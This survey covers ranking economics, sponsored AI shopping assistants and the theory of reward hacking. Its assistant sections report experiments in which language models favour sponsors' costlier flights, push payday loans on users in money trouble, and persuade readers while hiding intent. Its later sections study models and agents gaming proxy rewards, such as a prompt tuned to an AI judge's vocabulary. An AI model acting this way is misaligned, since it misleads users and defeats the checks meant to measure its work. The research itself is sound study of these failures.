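Both simulated rankings are much better for customers than the order Expedia used. By these estimates, a customer who books would gain about $10 if Expedia replaced its own ranking with the welfare ranking, and about $3 less if it switched to the revenue ranking instead. Poor prediction may therefore have hurt customers more than pursuing revenue would have. The comparison is a little unfair to Expedia, because the simulated rankings were built with the same model of customers that was used to evaluate them.

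The small conflict between the site's interests and its users' also depends on how the site earns its money. Greminger assumes that the site takes the same percentage of every booking, and does not model sponsored positions. If one hotel pays a 25% commission and a similar one pays 10%, the site can gain from promoting the first without attracting extra bookings.

### Personalisation by shops that also want profit

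A shop can pursue profit and still give customers a better ranking than they had before. Morozov, Donnelly and Kanodia (2023), in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, analysed an experiment in which a large online retailer randomly showed some customers personalised rankings and others a single bestseller list. Customers with personalised rankings searched more and bought more. The researchers then fitted a model to work out the retailer's aims, and found that its algorithm gave some weight to profit but that customers still gained substantially compared with the bestseller list.

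Retailers may benefit from serving customers well because satisfied customers return. That would limit how far a retailer wants to push profitable products, at least where customers can shop elsewhere. But an algorithm that gives weight to profit might still help customers less than the same algorithm would without that weight.

*Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) reports a longer experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair, which measured whether customers were happy with what they had bought. It covered 9 million customers from January 2020 to December 2021. Customers who saw personalised rankings were 10% less likely to return a product than those who saw a bestseller ranking, and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. Fewer returns are better evidence of welfare than more clicks, because a customer who returns a chair has usually found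 it worse than expected.

Korganbekova and Zuber also simulated browsers clearing customers' history after seven days of inactivity, as Safari may do. In the simulation, the algorithm fell back on popular products, and customers' welfare dropped by about 30%, from $25 to $18. This is evidence against the suggestion that people should delete cookies to get a less personalised ranking, at least for furniture.

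Wayfair's immediate profit would hardly change in that simulation, because popular products from large sellers are cheaper to ship. A shop can therefore have little short-term reason to prevent a large loss to its customers, even if it doesn't want to harm them.

### Measuring favouritism

Regulators worry most about platforms that favour their own products. It is hard to say where those products should have ranked. Reimers and Waldfogel (2023), in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, take as their baseline the rankings that the platform couldn't change to make customers better off without making sellers worse off, or the reverse. They count any other ranking as biased.

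In their model, the platform ranks products by the score

κ₁ × ln(price) + κ₂ × appeal + ψ × favoured.

Appeal is how attractive the product is to customers at its current price, wherever it ranks. The last variable is 1 for products that the platform has a special reason to promote and 0 for the rest. The ranking is best for customers if κ₁ is zero, and it maximises sellers' revenue if κ₁ and κ₂ are equal. Both rankings are unbiased if ψ is zero.

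A ranking that is unbiased in this sense can still leave users worse off. A hotel site that ranked purely for revenue would count as unbiased, although Greminger estimates that its customers would be about $3 worse off than with the welfare ranking. The definition treats a ranking as biased only if the platform sacrifices the combined interests of customers and sellers to its own.

Researchers can look for bias in two ways. In a *characteristics test*, they check whether favoured products rank higher than others with similar prices, reviews and other visible features. In an *outcome test*, they check whether favoured products sell less than others in the same position. If they do, the platform has probably placed them too high. The characteristics test is unreliable when favoured products are attractive in ways that the data don't record. In simulations where Reimers and Waldfogel knew the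 true answer, the characteristics test was right 78% of the time and the outcome test 98%.

They applied the tests to Amazon's daily page of about 50 discounted ebooks, from April to July 2022. About a sixth of the titles came from Amazon's own publishing arm. Amazon's titles ranked about 24% better than similar books from other publishers, and sold half as many copies as other books in the same position. Both results point to favouritism, but the tests give very different estimates of its size. In one version of the analysis, the estimated advantage was about 5 places under the characteristics test and about 43 under the outcome test.

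The sales figures are estimates based on Amazon's sales ranks. Almost all of Amazon's own titles are also available through its subscription service, which may distort the comparison with other publishers. Even an accurate count of places wouldn't measure how much readers lost. They may have lost little if the books have close substitutes, as Amazon's own brands did in the experiment by Farronato and colleagues.

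Expedia owns no hotels, so Reimers and Waldfogel compared chains with independent hotels there. Chain hotels ranked about 0.7 places lower than similar independents and were 0.8 percentage points more likely to attract a booking from the same position. Both tests therefore suggest a small bias against chains. On Spotify's weekly lists of new music, they tested whether songs from the major record labels, which own shares in the company, ranked higher than they deserved. Across the three companies, the two tests sometimes gave conflicting results, so a finding of bias can depend on which test a regulator chooses.

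### AI assistants with sponsors

AI assistants now recommend products and sometimes buy them, and some of the companies that run them sell advertising. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), Google can place advertisements above, below and in some markets inside its AI-written search summaries, while Microsoft keeps them separate from its Copilot assistant's answers. An advertisement beside an answer does not change the recommendation, but the newest experiments test what happens when the sponsor's interests do.

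In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models act as booking assistants for a travel company. The company's instructions encouraged the models to favour certain airlines but did not require it. Each model could recommend a sponsored flight or, as the baseline, a similar one at little more than half the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Newer models have since replaced these and may behave differently.

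On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. This may limit the loss of welfare, since a few hundred dollars matter less to a wealthy traveller. But the same assistant can give some users worse advice than others, and users cannot tell from their own conversations whether this is happening to them.

Users can remove most of the effect by first asking for a neutral comparison table. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight experiment with twelve models, ten of them open-weight (anyone can download and run them). When the user asked for the table first, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weight models and from 53% to zero for two OpenAI models. The table makes the bias easy to correct because it shows the sponsored flight's price next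 to that of the cheaper one.

Comparing prices helps less when the sponsored product is itself harmful. In another test, users described money troubles to assistants whose sponsors were payday lenders. The two OpenAI models promoted such loans in all 200 trials and the open-weight models in 96%. (The count includes warnings against the loans, though a check of 30 replies suggested that these were rare.)

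The exact percentages in this research are sensitive to small technical choices. Maier and colleagues found that choices missing from the original description could shift a rate by tens of percentage points. With one early setting, the measured share of answers with sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, while the original results implied about 65%. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) also notes that most research on AI product advice relies on questions written by researchers and on direct access to the models, instead of the apps that consumers use.

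### How people respond to a sponsored assistant

No traveller made a choice in the flight experiments. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular ebook readers each pick a book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers made a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so people who ignored sponsorship would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

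Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, or zero if they noticed nothing. The table shows the average score.

| How the sponsored books appeared | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
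| Chatbot argued for them, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot argued for them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Persuasion had a large effect here, but position alone had little. Knowing about a bias is evidently not enough to make people correct for it. The warning and labels told people about the bias and which books it favoured, but the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant.

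Whether the participants lost anything is less clear. After choosing, they could swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the differences between groups were not significant, so the participants the chatbot had persuaded seemed to value their books about as much as the others did. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and by 1 point in the search group.

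The design makes a small loss likely. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so these were as good on average as the rest, and no seller paid to promote them. A real sponsor may promote a product that is worse or costs more, as in the flight experiments. The $1 offer also can't show whether a book is worth $2 or $10 to someone. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can greatly change what people choose, but gives little evidence of how much they would lose if a seller paid for the recommendations.

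Broderick (2026), in *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands*, reports research finding that consumers reject about six in ten of the products that AI shopping assistants propose. Rejection protects people from suggestions they can recognise as bad, but it helps less when an assistant steers them subtly through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) explores this kind of steering by a sponsored agent in a simulation with invented preferences, and warns against drawing conclusions about real people's welfare or existing shops.

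An assistant that works only for the buyer has no sponsors, but sellers can still influence it. In a mock shop built by Allouah and colleagues, AI agents were less likely to buy a product with a "Sponsored" tag and more likely to buy one that the shop endorsed. The tags were assigned at random, so neither reaction helped the agents find better products, though tags in a real shop might carry some information. Rewriting a product's description to appeal to the agents significantly raised its sales in a quarter of the tests. The agents also made plain mistakes. For example, when several products differed only slightly in price and were otherwise identical, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest about 9% of the time.

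### An honest shortlist that leaves some shoppers worse off

Even an assistant with no bias towards any seller can harm some users, because which products it shows together affects how people compare them. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models a platform that sells two of three products. Its AI assistant can find all three, knows what each shopper wants and recommends the best two. Shoppers then compare the pair, but give too much weight to price or quality, whichever differs more in relative terms.

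Suppose a shopper values product A at 10, B at 8 and C at 4. Before the assistant is introduced, the platform sells A for 5.2 and C for 3. A is worth 2.5 times as much as C but costs only 1.7 times as much, so quality stands out more than price. The shopper buys A and gains 4.8 points.

The assistant then adds B, which costs 3.5, and competition lowers the price of A to 5. The assistant correctly recommends A, which would give the shopper 5 points, and B, which would give 4.5. But A is worth only 1.25 times as much as B and costs 1.43 times as much, so price now stands out. If the shopper counts quality at half its true value, A seems to give 5 − 5 = 0 points and B seems to give 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. The shopper buys B and ends up with 4.5 points, less than before, even though the best product was on the shortlist and had become cheaper.

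This resembles the argument for weak alternatives in Song and colleagues' model, since a shortlist of A and C would have led the shopper to A. In Guo and colleagues' model, these losses can occur even when shoppers as a group gain. An agent that picks the product avoids the faulty comparison, and the shopper only has to approve the purchase.

The assistant also affects prices, and does not always lower them. B may appear next to A for some shoppers and next to C for others, but its seller can set only one price. If the seller cuts that price to attract shoppers who care little about quality, it earns less from those who would have paid more. The seller of B may therefore keep the price high, which allows the seller of A to charge more as well.

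The platform earns commission only on the two products it sells, so it also has to decide which ones to carry. In the model, once the platform has AI, no AI design is better for it than selling A and B and letting an agent choose. Yet both the platform and shoppers as a group can end up worse off under this design than if the platform had no AI and sold A and C.

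## When does optimising a proxy lower the true objective?

A recommender that sorts a fixed list can do no more harm than the worst item on the list. A language model writes its own outputs, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely, including some that the score's designers never thought of. If the score is far too high for one response in a million, users will almost never see that response before training, but training can make it common.

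### Training on a score

The standard framework for this is *reinforcement learning*. At each step, an AI system is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a policy is the total reward it collects on average, usually with less weight on later rewards:

J = Σ F(s, a) × R(s, a), summed over all states s and actions a,

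where R is the reward and F counts how often the policy takes action a in state s, with the same weights. For a chatbot, researchers often treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action. The value of the policy is then the average reward of its responses.

Designers can't measure the *true reward* they care about, so they train on a *proxy reward*. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), they build this proxy from human annotations, labels from other AI systems or programs that check the output. A *reward model* is a proxy learned from such judgements. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward in ways that lower the true reward. It is an instance of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..."

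To limit the damage, developers usually keep the trained policy π close to the policy π₀ they started with. They maximise

average proxy reward − λ × KL, where KL = Σ π(y) × ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), summed over all responses y.

The *KL divergence* is zero if the two policies are identical, and grows as training makes rare responses common. A smaller λ means a weaker penalty. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives the policy that solves this problem:

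π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ),

where r(y) is the proxy reward of response y. The exponential is the same as in the Plackett-Luce model, with λ in place of the user's noise. As λ approaches zero, the policy gives only the highest-scoring response.

### When the proxy leaves something out

A proxy can go wrong by leaving out something the user values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a user whose welfare rises with several attributes of the world. These attributes compete for a limited resource, so beyond some point the system can raise one only by lowering another. The proxy rises with some attributes but omits at least one, and the system keeps optimising until it can't raise the proxy any further.

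If this process settles down, every attribute the proxy ignores ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the system could lower an ignored attribute slightly, use the freed resource to raise one that the proxy measures, and get a higher score.

Suppose a feed has 100 places, which it fills with x entertaining clips and y informative articles. The user's welfare is √x + √y, so each extra item of a kind adds less than the one before. The proxy is x, the number of clips.

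| Clips | Articles | User's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 95 | 5 | 12.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

A feed that starts with 20 clips improves at first, so early tests would support the proxy. But it ends up as the worst possible 100-item feed for the user.

Omitting articles from the proxy harms the user much more here than giving them too little weight. A system that maximises 2√x + √y, which counts clips double, shows 80 clips and 20 articles. The user loses 0.7 points compared with the best feed, whereas the loss is 4.1 points when the proxy omits articles.

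Even a proxy that ignores an attribute entirely can be harmless. If each clip were worth 2 points and each article 1, regardless of how many the feed already had, a feed of only clips would be best. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the condition under which harm is guaranteed. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state of the world that is either impossible or undesirable. This holds if each attribute matters less, or becomes harder to raise, the more of it there is. The loss can then be arbitrarily large if an ignored attribute can fall far enough. In the feed, the loss is limited because the number of articles can't fall below zero.

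In one example, a recommender has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. If it optimises a proxy that includes only two of them, welfare eventually falls below its starting level, whichever two are chosen.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to forbid the system from changing the attributes the proxy ignores, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. In the feed, the system could then not change anything, because every new clip has to replace an article. The second is to keep revising the proxy so that it counts whatever matters most at the moment. In the feed, this means rewarding clips until there are 50 and then stopping. This second remedy works only if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and if people can tell what they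 are losing.

### Why almost every proxy can mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy *unhackable* if switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward. An imperfect proxy can be unhackable. For example, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant always gives the wrong number but still always favours the right policy, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*.

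Skalse and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot cleans each room either completely or not at all.

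Even this second proxy can fail if a robot's choices are random. A robot that has a one-in-ten chance of cleaning the attic each day and does nothing else averages 0.1 points on both measures. A robot that cleans only the kitchen every day averages 1 point on the true objective but 0 on the proxy, so the worse robot scores higher on the proxy.

The same thing happens with three responses that have true rewards of 10, 6 and 0. Suppose the proxy ranks them correctly but scores them 10, 4 and 0. A policy that always gives the second response has a higher expected true reward than one that gives the first or third with equal probability (6 against 5), but a lower expected proxy score (4 against 5).

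To rule out every such conflict, the proxy must place the second response at the same point between the worst and the best as the true reward does. On the lottery scale used earlier for films, the true reward places it at 60% and the proxy at 40%. The proxy therefore wrongly ranks the second response below every lottery that gives the best response with a chance between 40% and 60%, and otherwise the worst. An inversion also produces a conflict, between a policy that always gives one of the inverted responses and a policy that always gives the other.

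Skalse and colleagues prove the general version. If a system can choose any stochastic policy, meaning one that may act at random, an unhackable proxy either ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or is constant. (The third possibility, a constant true reward, is of no practical interest.)

Considering only policies that do well on the proxy doesn't remove the conflict between the proxy and the true objective. In the example, a policy that gives the first response 90% of the time and the second 10% has a true value of 9.6 and a proxy score of 9.4. A policy that gives the first response 95% of the time and the third 5% has a true value and a proxy score of 9.5. The proxy ranks the worse policy higher, but choosing it would lose only 0.1 points of true value.

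If the system has only finitely many policies to choose from, useful unhackable proxies do exist, except when all the policies lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this exception to the original theorem. It applies, for instance, when there are three policies and one is a coin toss between the other two. Every proxy that isn't constant then ranks the policies either as the true reward does or in reverse. The paper also extends the impossibility result to systems that have the right reward but plan with an inaccurate model of their environment.

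These theorems do not show that optimising a hackable proxy always lowers the true objective. The proxy that scores the three responses 10, 4 and 0 is hackable, but a system that fully maximises it will always give the first response, which is also the best by the true objective. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict" and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The definition counts every conflict equally, including those where training is unlikely to find the better policy. Their example is that a system learning to wash dishes will probably not discover a way to solve climate change.

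### Proxies that start out well

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, require only that the proxy reward correlate positively with the true reward over the behaviour of a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving or a chatbot before it is trained on the proxy. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

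One example is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow. Among human drivers, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys, so speed looks like a sensible proxy for journey time. Autonomous cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the slip roads onto the motorway. Traffic on the motorway sped up, but the cars behind them on the slip roads waited indefinitely.

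Gans gives a small example in which even a strong correlation between the proxy and the true objective does not ensure that optimising the proxy improves the objective. A chatbot can answer a prompt in three ways. The proxy combines the chance that the answer is acceptable with a feature that evaluators reward but that is unrelated to acceptability.

| Response | Share before training | Chance of being acceptable | Proxy reward |
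|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 90% | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 60% | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 40% | 0.64 |

Before training, 74% of responses are acceptable, and the correlation between acceptability and the proxy is 0.88. But the third response has the highest proxy reward, so as the penalty shrinks, the model comes to give that response most of the time.

| Penalty weight (λ) | Share of third response | Acceptable answers |
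|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 74% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 82% |
| 0.035 | 7% | 86% |
| 0.01 | 23% | 78% |
| 0.005 | 69% | 55% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 40% |

Training helps at first because it replaces the second response with the first, and the proxy ranks those two correctly. Once the second response has almost disappeared, training can raise the proxy further only by replacing the first response with the third.

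The damage can also occur without training, when a system samples several answers from the original chatbot and shows the one with the highest proxy reward. The share of acceptable answers shown falls from 84% with four samples to 47% with 100, because 100 samples nearly always include the rare third response.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on how bad things can get. If ρ is the correlation under the base policy, and we measure both gains in standard deviations under that policy, then

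gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)) / ρ.

For a chatbot, χ² is Σ π(y)²/π₀(y) − 1. Like the KL divergence, it measures distance from the base policy, but it grows much faster when the new policy favours responses that are rare under the base policy. In Gans's example, the policy with λ = 0.1 has a χ² of 0.36, and the formula guarantees that at least 80% of its answers are acceptable (the true figure is 82%). A policy that always gives the third response has a χ² of 49, and the guaranteed minimum falls to 37%, well below the starting point.

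The formula suggests penalising χ² divergence instead of KL divergence. For systems that take many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend comparing how often two policies reach each state, as well as how they act there. In a simulator of diabetes care, a policy whose actions were almost identical to the base policy's, with slightly less insulin at each step, eventually took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

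They tested this in five simulated tasks. The table shows the median true reward. Higher is better, and the scales differ between tasks. For the chatbot, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.3 | −57.4 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.3 | −29.6 | −10.7 | −2.7 |
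| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.9 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

Training on the proxy always did worse than the base policy without a penalty and always did better with one, although in the pandemic task it achieved only a small part of the possible gain. These results somewhat overstate the benefit a designer could expect, because they are for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A designer who can't observe the true reward can't choose the strength this way, and can only guess the correlation that the formula requires.

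Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build on this by training against the worst true reward consistent with an assumed correlation. Their guarantee is tighter. For the policy that always gives Gans's third response, it is 40%, which exactly matches the actual result. In their experiments, their method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. Neither guarantee covers actions that the base policy never takes, because a correlation under that policy gives no information about them.

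### Rare responses with enormous scores

The usual KL penalty can fail even if the trained policy stays extremely close to the original. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. Whether the penalty works depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

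Suppose the chance that the proxy's error exceeds t is 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. For a large t, a policy could raise that chance to 10/t and otherwise behave as before, which adds at least about 10 points to its average proxy reward. If t is 1,000, this changes 1% of responses, and the KL divergence from the original policy is 0.15. If t is a million, it changes one response in 100,000, and the divergence is 0.0003. Average proxy reward can therefore rise by any amount with almost no KL penalty.

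When the error has a light tail, the penalty limits such gains. If the chance of an error above t is exp(−t), the same 10 points require a KL divergence of about 10 in both cases, because errors that large are rare to begin with.

The heavy-tailed policy gives almost the same responses as the original, so its true reward need not be any higher. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic, but it makes optimisation useless, not necessarily harmful. They show only that such policies exist, and whether training finds one depends on the training process. Capping the proxy reward would prevent the problem, but a cap can be a mistake when extreme outcomes matter. For example, a system that trades shares should account for rare but enormous losses.

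If errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the true reward, the news is good. As developers relax the penalty, the true reward rises without limit, provided that it has no upper bound. Being right on average isn't enough, however. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the error averages zero at every level of true reward. But responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 have large random errors, while the rest have none. The highest scores then nearly always go to middling responses with lucky errors. However high a score we demand, the average true reward of what we select approaches only 1. (The paper gives this limit as 0, but among the middling responses, those closest to 1 need the least luck.)

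Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that errors and true reward are unrelated. If both follow a joint normal distribution, selecting responses with ever higher proxy rewards raises the average true reward by

Cov(true, proxy) / Var(proxy)

points for each extra point of proxy. For a normal distribution, then, a positive correlation at the start is all we need, however hard we optimise. Gans's chatbot goes wrong because its responses don't follow this pattern: a rare one breaks the rule that holds for the common ones.

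In the other case, the errors are heavy-tailed and the largest ones tend to occur where the true reward is low. Selecting for the proxy then drives the true reward down to its minimum, so optimisation is harmful and not merely useless. A lighter tail makes the true reward fall faster here, which reverses the usual advice to prefer lighter tails. The effect of optimisation therefore depends on which responses have the large errors, as well as on how large the errors get.

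In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two small open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found rewards that looked mostly light-tailed. Yet earlier experiments with small reward models had found that the true reward eventually fell during optimisation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the reward models' errors depended on the true reward, and that optimising for those errors therefore made responses worse.

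More recent work has found that the fall isn't inevitable. According to Wahi, a 2025 analysis of selection among sampled outputs identified four possible patterns: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. Wahi also describes a production system whose developers optimised its prompt instead of training the model. The proxy was the share of the system's explanations that an AI judge approved, and one change to the prompt raised it from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

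### Small differences between proxies

These results show that optimising a proxy can do harm, but they reveal little about which errors cause it. Suppose we lower the proxy reward of Gans's third response from 0.64 to 0.61 and change nothing else. The proxy's correlation with acceptability rises only from 0.88 to 0.91. The proxy still wrongly ranks the third response above the second, so it remains hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. But training without a penalty now ends with the first response, and 90% of answers are acceptable instead of 40%.

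Laidlaw and colleagues' definition distinguishes the two proxies only by checking the true reward after optimisation. To predict the difference, we need to know which response the proxy overrates and whether the proxy scores it above the best response. This predicts only the final policy, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that an error too small to change that policy can still slow training.

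## Which errors in a reward function do damage, and which help?

Errors in a reward function's highest scores usually do the most damage. But training can stall on a fairly good response long before it reaches the best one, and an error that prevents stalling can help.

### Errors in the highest scores

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculate what happens when a proxy puts responses in the wrong order. In their model, the true rewards of a chatbot's responses before training follow a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The proxy uses the same range of scores but may give them to the wrong responses. Let g(u) be the true reward of the response that the proxy scores at u. Training with a KL penalty of weight λ then ends with an expected true reward of

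∫₀¹ g(u) × exp(u/λ) du / (λ(exp(1/λ) − 1)).

The exponential gives high-scoring responses more weight, and the denominator makes the weights add up to 1. The trained chatbot's KL divergence from the original depends only on λ, because the scores have the same distribution whichever responses receive them. An error therefore changes how good the trained chatbot is without changing this divergence.

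When λ is 0.2, a correct proxy gives an expected true reward of 0.8068. Reversing the order of the top 10% of responses lowers this to 0.8035, a drop of less than half a percent. Reversing the bottom 10% instead lowers it by 0.00004. The error at the top lowers the expected reward about 90 times as much because the two groups' scores are 0.9 apart and exp(0.9/0.2) = exp(4.5) ≈ 90.

| Penalty weight (λ) | Correct proxy | Top 10% reversed | Bottom 10% reversed | Bottom 90% reversed |
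|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.807 | 0.803 | 0.807 | 0.493 |
| 0.05 | 0.950 | 0.923 | 0.950 | 0.842 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.910 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The loss from the top reversal grows as the penalty weakens because the policy gives high-scoring responses more often. Responses with scores in the top 10% make up 40% of the policy's responses when λ is 0.2 and 86% when it is 0.05. With almost no penalty, the policy always gives the response with the highest score, which is actually the worst of the top 10%, with a value of 0.9. The loss cannot exceed 0.1 because the reversal never changes a response's score by more than that. Weakening the penalty therefore raises the expected reward at first, to a peak of about 0.925, and then lowers it slightly.

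Zhang and colleagues say performance collapses when the proxy is wrong about the best responses. In their model, a collapse requires either reversing a larger share of responses or giving top scores to much worse ones. For instance, swapping the scores of the best 1% and the worst 1% lowers performance by 0.048 when λ is 0.2, about 15 times as much as reversing the whole top 10%. With almost no penalty, the swap eliminates nearly all performance. Gans's chatbot failed similarly because its worst response had the highest score.

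They also conclude that a proxy can guide training well even if it ranks only the best responses correctly. The last column of the table shows that this depends on the penalty. When λ is 0.2, 60% of responses still come from the bottom 90% of scores, so reversing the order of that 90% makes the chatbot slightly worse than it was before training, when it averaged 0.5. When λ is 0.01, the same error does almost no harm.

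### Teaching a reward function to tell good answers apart

To test their theory, Zhang and colleagues used *rubrics*, which are lists of weighted criteria for a good answer. An AI model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt and refined it by comparing pairs of answers. In one medical case, two answers diagnosed a dangerous blood clot, and each scored 18 out of 20. The refined rubric added criteria, including urgent imaging, and the answers scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

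Some pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which gives good answers, and others from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most diverse set used answers from 16 strong models. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each set of rubrics and had GPT-4.1 compare the trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The first three columns of figures show how often the trained model won, and the last two show how often each set of rubrics ranked two answers in the same order as GPT-4.1.

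| Rubrics | General prompts | Health | Finance | Accuracy on strong answers | Accuracy on weak answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.2% | 10.8% | 5.8% | – | – |
| First version | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One stronger pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four stronger pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
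| Four stronger, diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

(Accuracy can fall below 50% because ties count as wrong.)

The most informative comparison is between rubrics refined with one good pair and those refined with one stronger pair. The good pair made the rubrics more accurate on weak answers, and the stronger pair did so on strong answers. Training worked better with the stronger pair in all three areas, as the theory predicts. The last two rows fit the theory less well, because the diverse pairs gave better results despite lower accuracy on strong answers.

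GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so the win rates may partly reflect its own biases. Using one model for both was a deliberate choice, to rule out disagreement between the two roles. HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria set by experts, provides a separate check. The trained model scored 0.291 on it when the rubrics were refined using one good pair, 0.316 with one stronger pair and 0.351 with four diverse pairs. In longer training runs, models trained with the first version of the rubrics, or with rubrics refined using a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. Those trained with the most refined rubrics kept their gains much longer.

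### Why training can stall on a mediocre output

The formula in *Chasing the Tail* describes the end result of training. It gives more weight to higher scores, so the expected reward is highest when the proxy ranks every response correctly, and no error can help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, by Shang, Strauss and colleagues, instead analyses how long training takes to reach that result under *policy gradient*, the main method for training language models on a reward.

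In the simplest version of their model, each output y has a strength, and its probability π(y) is proportional to the exponential of that strength. Training changes the strength at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − V),

where r(y) is the output's reward and V is the average reward of what the policy currently produces. Outputs that score below average lose strength, so a wrong score in that range usually matters little. Outputs that the policy rarely produces change slowly, whatever their scores.

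The same formula explains why training can neglect the best output. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and three bad ones have −1 each. The table shows how fast each output's strength changes at the start of training, first with these true rewards and then with a proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre output −1.

| Output | Probability at the start | Change with true rewards | Change with the proxy |
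|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | +0.05 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each bad output | 15% | −0.15 | −0.015 |

With the true rewards, the mediocre output gains strength eight times as fast as the best one, because the policy produces it ten times as often. According to the equations, the best output's probability drops from 5% to about 0.02% before it starts to recover, even though its reward is the highest. By then the policy almost always produces the mediocre output, so the average reward is close to 0.8 and the mediocre output's strength barely changes. The best output still earns more than the average, but the policy produces it too rarely for this to have much effect.

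The proxy removes this trap, so the best output's probability rises from the start and reaches 90% about 2,000 times sooner than with the true rewards. Shang and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated this case, and the delay grew as they made the best output less likely at the start.

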